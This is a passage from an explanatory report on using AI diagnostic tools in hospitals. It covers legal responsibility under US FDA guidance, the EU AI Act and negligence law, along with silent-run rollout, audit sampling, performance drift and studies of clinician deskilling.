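| AI acts alone, people audit samples | Low for each decision, on one narrow task | Usually, at the next scheduled test | Months | Screening for diabetic eye disease |

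## Assigning legal and professional responsibility

A hospital needs to know in advance who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, whichever arrangement it chooses. Device law determines whether a regulator checks the software before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and hospitals, and negligence law determines who pays when a patient is harmed. Courts have decided very few cases about AI in medicine, and much of what lawyers write about it is therefore prediction.

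### Developer, hospital and clinician

The developer is liable for product defects and missing warnings. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) gives the example of Philips, which recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because the foam inside them broke down. Patients sued, and liability fell on the company, not on the doctors who had recommended the machines. A wrong answer from an LLM is harder to call a defect, because every model makes some mistakes and a doctor decides whether to act on the answer. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, expects much of the risk to stay with doctors because they make that decision.

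The hospital is responsible for choosing and running the tool, including testing it, training staff and auditing its use, while the clinician is responsible for the clinical decision. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, believes physicians face the biggest risk. Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that they had final responsibility even when they used AI. Some wanted to share that responsibility if they had followed the software's instructions properly.

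Contracts can shift the cost of a lawsuit between these parties, so a hospital should read the vendor's indemnity clause, which states who pays for which claims. It should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers the tool. Some American insurers now cover heavy users of AI only for FDA-approved uses. Read literally, this limit could exclude software the FDA doesn't regulate.

### The four-part test in US law

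In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
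3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion makes image-reading software a device, and the third does the same for software that advises patients directly. The fourth is the hardest for LLMs to meet. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets the statute, recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. In one of the guidance's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device, partly because the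 doctor can't see which information it took from the record or what influenced its advice.

An LLM that names a disease and adds two references would probably fail the test for similar reasons. One that cites the patient's findings, lists what was missing and links to the guideline has a better chance of passing. But the test considers what the software lets a doctor check, not how well doctors check it. CORA's physicians could read its sources, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

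Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance before selling it. If software passes, it reaches hospitals without the FDA checking its accuracy, so the hospital's own testing matters more.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version complained that it imposed conditions not in the statute, including a requirement that software offer more than one option. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

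Under the FDA's own text, such software remains a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce the rules. It could reverse that choice without action by Congress. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) goes further and describes the software as potentially outside the device definition.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The closest the agency comes is an example in which software may present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But a doctor wants a second opinion to establish whether the alternatives are improbable, and a model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis would meet the condition by its own estimate.

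The guidance's new leniency can also apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but not to software that predicts whether one will happen within 24 hours.

The FDA now considers urgent decisions and automation bias under the fourth criterion. It reasons that people rely on software more when they have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency's only source is an aerospace paper from 2004. Newer trials by Qazi and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues show that clinicians follow wrong advice, but neither trial compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones. The FDA's assumption is plausible, but the agency should be able to cite better evidence for it.

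### One diagnosis in an emergency

Suppose an LLM reads the notes of the 58-year-old man with chest pain and gives a single answer, a heart attack.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met if the LLM reads a doctor's written report of the heart tracing, but not if it analyses the tracing itself |
| 2. Medical information | Met, because the notes contain symptoms, vital signs and test results |
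| 3. Recommendation to a professional | Not met, because a single diagnosis counts as a specific output, and the new leniency doesn't apply when aortic dissection is a real possibility |
| 4. Independent review | Not met, because the doctor has to act within minutes |

The LLM is therefore a device. The FDA gives nearly the same example, software that uses reported heart tracings and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack, and classes it as a device. Listing dissection as a second possibility would help the LLM meet the third criterion, but it would still fail the fourth because of urgency alone.

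The same LLM might not be regulated when it suggests causes for a patient's months of tiredness, if it clearly shows the basis for its suggestions. A hospital-wide product can therefore contain both regulated and unregulated functions. Regulation also depends on the software's intended use, so a general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for emergency diagnosis may stay outside device law even if an emergency doctor uses it for that. No regulator would then have checked that use, and the doctor and hospital would find it harder to blame the maker.

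### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text after this summer's amendments. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Article names.

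Awareness is a modest goal, and even physicians trained in AI did much worse with flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A developer could comply by adding a warning to the instructions, but a hospital would learn more by asking for the tool's correct resistance rate.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
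- make sure that the data it enters are relevant, so far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Under Article 25, a hospital can also become the legal provider, with the developer's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that builds a diagnostic service on a general LLM could therefore take on far more duties than it expects.

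### Why August 2028 applies to most diagnostic software

Medical software is high-risk under Article 6 if EU medical-device law covers it and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the great majority of AI medical devices meet both conditions. The main exceptions are some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

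The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two starting dates for the high-risk rules:

| Starting date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Products under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices |

Diagnostic software normally falls under the second date. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so diagnostic software that also ranks patients by urgency may have to meet the earlier date. These dates became law when the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

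The AI Act applies alongside medical-device law. A manufacturer must satisfy both, though it can combine the paperwork, and the European Commission may lift AI Act requirements where device law already has equivalent ones. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. That proposal is separate from the amendment now in force and is not law, so hospitals shouldn't base their plans on it.

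The high-risk rules do not apply to systems put on the market before the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors often replace the LLMs in their products, so a product may not stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not bind a hospital using ordinary diagnostic software until 2028. Device law does apply to the product, and organisations that use AI must already take measures under the Act to support their staff's understanding of it.

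The United Kingdom has not adopted the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to its hospitals, which remain subject to UK device rules and the law of negligence.

### How courts judge negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must usually show that the care fell below the legal standard and that this caused harm. In the United States, the standard is broadly what a reasonably competent physician would have done in similar circumstances. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a group of legal experts whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law. The restatement gives less weight to what doctors customarily do and more to whether the care was reasonable, including whether it followed evidence-based guidelines. Courts can choose whether to adopt it.

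In the UK, a doctor must act in line with a responsible body of medical opinion that stands up to reasoning, as the law firm Kennedys explains. A doctor who does so is not negligent, even if other doctors disagree.

Srivastava said in October 2025 that no documented American malpractice case had centred on AI. Medical Economics cites *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether an FDA authorisation for new kinds of device could block injury claims. The case did not directly involve AI, but many AI devices reach the market by the same route. Experts can therefore offer only informed opinions on how existing principles will apply to AI advice.

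### Following wrong advice

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion remains responsible for the decision. A court would probably focus on whether a reasonable doctor would have noticed the mistake. Suppose the LLM had recommended a clot-preventing drug for the man with chest pain. If the notes recorded a large difference in blood pressure between his arms, "the computer suggested it" would be a poor defence. The doctor's defence would be much stronger if nothing in the notes or the examination pointed to aortic dissection, and the patient might then seek compensation from the hospital or the developer instead.

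If a doctor records a correct diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion and then abandons it, the record can count against the doctor when responsibility is assigned. Some doctors might therefore be tempted not to record a first diagnosis, but the hospital would then lose its evidence of how often wrong AI advice causes harm.

### Overruling right advice

David Simon, a law professor who studies medical liability, doubts that a patient's lawyer could soon use a correct AI suggestion to prove what the doctor should have known. He argues that the output could establish the standard of care only if using the AI had itself become the standard. The output might still matter as evidence that the doctor was shown the possible diagnosis.

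Whether the doctor was negligent should depend on their reasons at the time, not on the later diagnosis. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, reviewers considered only 28.4% of officers' decisions about red warnings justified, but some officers may have had good reasons they did not write down. A doctor who dismisses aortic dissection because a recent scan of the aorta was normal has a defence, but if they did not record that reason, they will have to persuade a court of it years later.

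### Not consulting a tool

Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor, has suggested that failing to ask AI for a second opinion could one day be malpractice. A spring 2026 opinion column in The American Bazaar treats his remark as a comment on changing expectations, not a statement of law. The law firm Kennedys said in 2025 that UK doctors have no duty to use AI, though it thinks a duty could develop where a tool has proved effective.

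Of the column's two main objections, the stronger is that the law has never required doctors to use every available tool, and that a duty to use one normally follows proof of benefit and then adoption. The other is about accuracy, and cites a study in which OpenEvidence answered about 34% of complex specialist cases correctly in its fast mode and about 40% in its deeper one. But a tool with 40% accuracy on very hard cases can still help, as RaDaR did with rare diseases, if doctors working alone do worse. No trial of a general diagnostic LLM has yet shown clearly better health for patients, and until one does, a court has little reason to require doctors to use such a tool.

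Causation is a further obstacle, because the patient would have to show that consulting the tool would more likely than not have changed the outcome. CORA's physicians gave 215 wrong answers before they saw its advice, and corrected 110 of them (51%) afterwards. If that rate applied in practice, the patient would barely meet that standard, and would still have to show that the right diagnosis would have led to effective treatment in time. A court would also consider the particular patient, perhaps by running the tool on the old notes, but the current model may give a different answer from the version available at the time.

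Simon expects AI to change the standard of care gradually, in some subspecialties before others. That seems the most realistic version of Hoffman's claim. Clinicians are most likely to have a duty to use an AI tool where it does one narrow task, most similar hospitals use it and trials support its use, as may happen in breast screening. Small clinics could reasonably object if courts based everyone's standard on what wealthy hospitals can afford.

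### Telling patients

Neither the AI Act nor US consent law gives patients a general right to know that a doctor consulted a diagnostic tool. The AI Act's duty to inform people about high-risk systems covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to most diagnostic software. Gerke says US consent law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. She makes exceptions for a patient who asks directly and for a tool that plays a material part in a procedure.

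Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), UK doctors have had to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) established that they need not discuss options they consider unreasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. The law firm Kennedys suggests that courts could extend the duty to AI options for diagnosis, but no court has done so.

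Gerke argues on ethical grounds that doctors should disclose more as the software's part in the decision grows. Hospitals would be sensible to adopt this policy before the law requires it. A doctor who uses the software to look up one possibility need not interrupt the consultation to mention it, but if an LLM drafted the diagnosis, the patient should know that and who checked it.

### What the record should contain

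None of these rules explicitly requires a note of what the AI advised, what the clinician decided and why.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it means for the record |
|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act and FDA guidance | Act in force, guidance not binding | The software should show its basis, its inputs and any missing data |
| AI Act, Article 12 | From August 2028 for most diagnostic software | The system must be able to log events automatically |
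| AI Act, Article 26 | From August 2028 for most diagnostic software | The hospital must keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| US and UK negligence law | In force | The notes are evidence of what the clinician knew and whether the decision was reasonable |
| Insurer's advice in Medical Economics | Commentary | Doctors should document their use of AI with a future court case in mind |

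An automatic log may show that the software listed dissection at 14:05 and that the doctor opened the list at 14:06, but not why the doctor dismissed the suggestion. Keeping logs for six months is also not long enough for negligence claims, because patients often sue years after the event. The hospital should keep the AI's opinion with the patient's record for as long as the rest of the notes.

A useful entry can be brief, but it should give the software's version, the time, the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's opinion, the final decision and the reason for it. For the man with chest pain, the reason might read: "AI listed dissection second. Blood pressure differs between arms. Clot-preventing drug withheld, urgent scan ordered." If the doctor consults a chatbot outside the record system, none of this is saved unless the doctor writes it down.

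Clinicians shouldn't have to write a paragraph about every AI suggestion. If they have to, they will paste in standard phrases, which are worthless as evidence. A hospital could require a written reason only when a clinician changes a diagnosis because of the AI or dismisses a condition that could kill quickly.

### Review without enough time

A duty to review software's advice does little for patients if the reviewer has no time to do it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention time. A hospital that gives a physician one minute per draft could argue that the physician has the required competence, training and authority. The physician could answer that "necessary support" must include enough time, and that no one can oversee a system effectively at that pace. The physician's reading fits the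 Act's purpose better, but no court has tested it.

The FDA treats software as a device when the patient's condition is too urgent to leave time for review, but it does not account for time pressure caused by a physician's workload. If a physician has thirty patients with stable rashes and one minute for each, a tool that drafts their diagnoses could still pass the fourth criterion because the cases are not urgent. The software would then escape regulation on the assumption that the physician can review its reasoning, even though a minute is too short to do so.

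A hospital may be liable for negligence if a harmed patient can show that its staffing made careful review impossible. But the physician who approved the draft is easier to blame, and a heavy workload is usually a weak defence for an individual doctor. When doctors don't have time to review carefully, making one of them responsible for every decision gives the patient someone to sue but doesn't make the diagnosis safer.

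A hospital can make physicians' duty to review AI drafts workable by timing reviews in a trial, capping the number of drafts per hour, and giving physicians the right to stop when they reach the cap. It should put these limits in writing and name the manager responsible for them. If the service is affordable only when physicians exceed the cap, the hospital should narrow its use or seek authorisation for the software to act alone, and should not describe the physician's signature as human oversight.

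## Monitoring the service and keeping clinicians' skills

An AI tool that passed its tests can perform worse a year later because its model, its patients or the records it reads have changed. Clinicians who use it may also get worse at working without it. A hospital can detect either problem only if it measured accuracy from the start, including before anyone saw the tool's advice.

### From silent run to full use

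A careful introduction has three stages:

1. In a silent run, the software gives a hidden opinion on every eligible patient while clinicians record their own diagnoses as usual. Reviewers later establish the correct diagnoses, so the hospital learns how accurate the clinicians and the software are separately.
2. In a limited release, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in one or two departments see the opinions. The software keeps running silently for the rest, as it did in Penda's first study, so the hospital can compare the two groups over the same weeks.
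3. In full use, every clinician in the chosen departments sees the opinions, and auditors check a sample of cases each quarter.

The silent run should last until it has included enough relevant patients. If a dangerous condition affects one patient in 200, a run of 2,000 patients will include only about ten cases.

Before the limited release, the hospital should also decide who can suspend the tool and under what conditions. Reasonable conditions include:

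- the vendor changes the model without telling the hospital
- the software stops receiving part of the record, or urgent warnings fail to appear, as happened early on at Penda
- a reviewer finds that the advice contributed to a death or serious injury
- the correct resistance rate falls so low that, by the reliance formula, clinicians lose as many right diagnoses as they gain.

A hospital can suspend the tool by returning it to silent mode, which protects patients from bad advice while the hospital collects the data it needs to find the fault. The hospital has to tell clinicians that the tool is suspended so that they don't wait for its warnings.

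### The silent run in Uganda

The non-profit Medic and Uganda's health ministry began a 2026 pilot in four Ugandan districts with a silent run. Community health workers there, known as Village Health Teams, see many patients with fever and need to know which of them have malaria. The pilot's software, HealthPulse AI, interprets photographs of malaria rapid tests (Medic, 2025) and doesn't suggest other causes of a fever.

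In the first phase, the software interpreted each case but the health workers could not see the result. After four months, a review workshop found very high agreement between the workers and the software, according to the news site iAfrica. This agreement could not have come from workers copying the software, a possibility nobody could have ruled out if the answers had been visible from the start.

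The pilot's percentage agreement, sample size and number of cases are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how precise the result is. Workers also did fewer tests than expected. Test kits ran out, phones and connections were unreliable, and supervision had gaps. A silent run is a good time to find such problems, since no one yet depends on the software.

In the second phase, planned to last three months, the workers see the AI's interpretation beside their own. Simply comparing the two phases could be misleading, because the supply of kits or the number of malaria cases may change between them. Hiding the interpretation from a randomly chosen group of workers would solve this.

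Silent runs can also test a tool in a new language. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a silent trial in Rwanda of how well LLMs answer health questions in Kinyarwanda. PATH planned to complete this trial before a larger one of an LLM tool.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

iAfrica treats the Ugandan first phase as having dealt with the question of accuracy, but agreement with health workers can't settle that question. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 malaria tests are positive, and that 30 of the 100 show a line so faint that both the worker and the software read them as negative. If they also read every other test correctly, they agree on all 1,000 tests and still miss 30% of the infections.

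When most results are negative, two readers will often agree by chance. If each called a random 10% of tests positive, they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy if the software has read the clinician's diagnosis first, because it may repeat that diagnosis, as GPT-4 often did in Everett and colleagues' trial. To measure accuracy, the hospital needs a diagnosis that is independent of both the clinician and the software, such as one based on a laboratory result.

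### What to log

For each patient, the hospital needs four diagnoses, recorded at different times.

| Item | When to record it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first diagnosis | Before the advice appears | How accurate clinicians are without the advice |
| AI advice, with the model version | Automatically, with the time the clinician opened it | How accurate the tool is, and whether clinicians read it |
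| Final diagnosis | When the clinician decides on treatment | Whether the advice changed the diagnosis |
| Later confirmed diagnosis | After tests, follow-up or expert review | Which of the other three were right |

The hospital can use these to calculate the accuracy of the first diagnoses, the advice and the final diagnoses, and the correct adoption and resistance rates. It should also count the extra tests that the advice prompted. An overall average can hide a serious failure, so the hospital should calculate each rate separately for junior and senior clinicians, for groups of patients and for dangerous diseases. Patients with cognitive or psychiatric disorders should be a separate group, because they had about twice the odds of a diagnostic error in the Swiss hospitals.

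Rates measured in small groups are unreliable. If chances to resist wrong advice were as frequent as in the CORA study, 2,000 cases divided among four groups of clinicians would give each group only about 32. The 95% confidence interval around a resistance rate of 65% would then run from about 48% to 79%. A hospital may have to combine several quarters of data to compare groups, and it shouldn't use such data to rank individual doctors.

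Confirmed diagnoses are also easier to get for some patients than others. When the clinician and the AI agree that a headache is harmless, nobody orders the scan that might prove them wrong. Auditors should therefore choose patients at random and find out what happened to them, for example by phoning them or checking whether another hospital admitted them.

### How many charts to audit

Suppose that clinicians follow wrong advice in 1% of cases. The chance that a randomly chosen chart does not show this error is 0.99, and the chance that none of *n* charts shows it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be no more than 0.05:

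**0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1**

The hospital therefore needs 299 charts. If auditors find no errors in them, they can be reasonably confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, though it may not be zero. If they find three, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. An audit of this size can detect a problem but is too small to show whether the error rate has doubled since last year.

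The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need 598 charts. A hospital-wide sample of 299 charts gives little information about a single department, which would need 299 of its own for the same assurance.

### Sampling disagreements first

Auditors find more errors per chart if they start with cases where the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's advice, because at least one of the two was usually wrong. In an invented example, a hospital handles 10,000 cases in a quarter. The final diagnosis is wrong in 20% of the 1,500 cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, and in 2% of the 8,500 where they agree.

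| How auditors choose 300 charts | Expected errors found among disagreements | Expected errors found among agreements |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all cases | 9 | 5 |
| Disagreements only | 60 | 0 |
| 150 from each group | 30 | 3 |

Checking only the charts where the clinician and AI disagree finds four times as many errors as checking a random sample. But it misses all 170 errors that the clinician and AI share, which are more than a third of the total. These may be the most dangerous errors, because nobody has a reason to question the diagnosis. Checking 150 charts where they agree and 150 where they disagree gives a 95% chance of finding at least one shared error.

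To estimate the overall error rate from the divided sample, auditors have to weight each group's error rate by the group's true share: 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.7%. Dividing the 33 errors by 300 charts would give 11%, more than twice the true rate.

Audits that compare the AI's advice with the clinician's diagnosis must use the clinician's *first* diagnosis. If they used the final one, a case where the clinician gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one would count as an agreement. When the AI gives its opinion first, there is no earlier diagnosis to compare, so auditors have to rely more on random samples.

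### Why performance changes, and when to retest

Hospitals can use a weak tool for a long time without noticing. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that had an area under the curve of only 0.63 in independent testing. This means that if one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher risk about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routine use had not exposed this weakness, though the result doesn't show that the model had deteriorated.

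A tool's performance can change for at least three reasons, the most obvious being a model update. A new version may be as accurate on average as the old one but make different mistakes. If both versions get 240 of 300 test cases right, the new one may still have corrected 15 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. Doctors should review the 15 new errors before the hospital accepts the update, in case several involve the same dangerous disease.

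A change in the mix of patients can change the value of a warning even if the software stays the same. In the earlier lung-clot example, one patient in ten had a clot and 47% of the warnings were right. In a clinic where one patient in 50 has a clot, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in only 14% of its warnings, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them.

Changes to the record template are the easiest to overlook. If a hospital moves the patient's history to a new field that the software doesn't read, the software no longer receives it, even though nothing is wrong with the model. A template that fills in "normal examination" by default is worse, because the software then receives a false finding.

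| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Rerun a fixed set of the hospital's own cases before release, and compare answers case by case |
| New department or group of patients | Start with a silent run there |
| New record template | Run the same cases in the old and new formats, and check that every field reaches the software |
| No known change | Test on a fresh sample of recent cases each quarter |

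The fixed set reveals changes in the model but not in the patients, so the hospital also needs the fresh sample. It should keep the fixed set private so that the vendor can't train on it. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version until testing ends. Between tests, staff can watch figures that don't need a confirmed diagnosis, such as the weekly share of patients with a warning or of records with an empty field. A sudden jump is a good reason to check the tool's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

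### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks possible polyps, and from then on it was on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

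The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6–10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53–0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

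AI may not have caused the fall, however. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. The extra patients partly filled appointments freed by the suspension, so total workload may have risen less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did, but the mix of patients may have changed in ways not reflected in their age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

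Two other results are reasons for caution. Detection on days with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A drop on those days would be odd if doctors had only got worse at working without AI, but it fits a change in patients or working conditions. The fall in detection without AI was also uneven, with about two-thirds of it coming from five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Some unusually high early rates may have returned to normal, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the centres that started highest.

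Even if AI was the cause, doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the software. Reduced attention would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), argues that doctors may instead have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. The study didn't measure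 how well doctors did those other tasks, so it can't confirm any improvement in them.

### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it, and counted how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

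| | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The apparent rise among the less experienced doctors mostly reflects who did the later examinations. Three of the seven, all with low initial rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, shows almost no change. These doctors might have improved with practice anyway, so the flat result could mean they learned less than they otherwise would have. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial makes a large loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

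In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed similar software in half of one hospital's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 matched patients from 2021 to 2023. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), they report that detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. But the groups may have differed despite the matching, since doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, their 2026 answer to critics, they attribute the gap in cancers mainly to unmeasured differences between patients and say that studies of deskilling vary too much for firm conclusions.

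A better test would measure unaided detection over the same period at centres with and without AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, some with AI software and some without. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But the study measured doctors' performance with the software available, not without it.

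All these studies concern finding polyps on a screen. Drawing up a list of diagnoses depends more on knowledge and reasoning than on constant visual attention, so the studies offer little guidance on whether doctors will become worse at it if they read an LLM's list every day.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

Trainees who always have AI may never acquire skills that experienced doctors can lose. The 2026 article *Deskilling dilemma* argues that trainees who reason with prompts perform well when the prompts are familiar but struggle when prompts are missing or misleading. Calafiore describes an editorial warning that polyp-marking software could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the software is taken away. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source provides data on trainees who learned this way.

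The little direct evidence suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with polyp-marking software and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others (difference 5.3 points, 95% CI 2.9–7.6). The software may have taught them what to look for by marking polyps they had missed.

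The confidence interval accounts for variation among the 6,000 patients but not among the six doctors. With three doctors in each group, one or two naturally careful people could produce the whole difference. The trainees also practised a task in which they could inspect each marked spot immediately, whereas a junior doctor who accepts an LLM's diagnosis may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether it was right.

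### Three remedies

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions and structured competency tests for trainees. The Polish study weakens the case for unaided sessions, because its doctors still worked without AI in 47% of the examinations after its introduction. If AI did cause their decline, frequent unaided practice failed to prevent it. Where the tool clearly helps patients, unaided sessions are better done on old cases or in simulation, so that no patient misses out on a useful warning.

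Periodic testing can show whether skills are declining across a group of doctors, but one doctor's score is too imprecise to show a decline reliably. A doctor who gets 15 of 20 cases right scores 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. A hospital should therefore test doctors as a group, using different cases of similar difficulty each time. It needs a baseline score from before the limited release, and the silent run is the last good opportunity to get one.

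Having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's advice is the best of the three remedies for everyday use. It gives them practice with every patient, keeps the AI's advice available in every case, and produces the data for the audit. It can fail if doctors put little thought into an answer they expect to revise, as some may have done in the GPT-5 trial in kidney medicine. The hospital can check for this by comparing these first diagnoses with the same doctors' answers in sessions where they know no advice will follow. If they do much better in those sessions, they still have the skill but are making less effort when they expect advice.

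Trainees need a stricter version, in which they explain their first diagnosis to a supervisor before they open the AI's opinion. *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers in Physicians Practice, goes further and says trainees should develop foundational skills before they learn to rely on AI. Orzeszko and colleagues' result, though small, is a reason not to ban the tools from early training altogether. A teaching hospital could instead give some trainees access from the start and others after a year, then test both groups without AI.

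## Estimating how common AI second opinions will be in 2030

Almost nine in ten American clinicians already use AI at work in some way, so a forecast that most doctors will use it in 2030 is safe but nearly useless. It is much harder to predict how often AI will give a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis, because nobody has measured how often it does so now. An estimate is possible, but it requires a precise question.

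### A question that can be settled

In the United States in 2030, in what share of non-trivial diagnoses will the clinician have seen an AI opinion on that patient's diagnosis before recording the final one? To settle this in 2031, researchers would have to agree on four things:

- **Country.** The United States has the best data on present use. The answer will probably be lower in Europe.
- **Diagnoses.** Two physicians read each record without knowing whether anyone consulted AI, and decide whether the diagnosis was non-trivial.
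- **Use.** The AI opinion has to concern this patient's diagnosis. General look-ups and note-taking don't count.
- **Measurement.** Independent researchers sample visits at random and ask clinicians the same day which tools they used, because a chat outside the record system leaves no trace in the notes.

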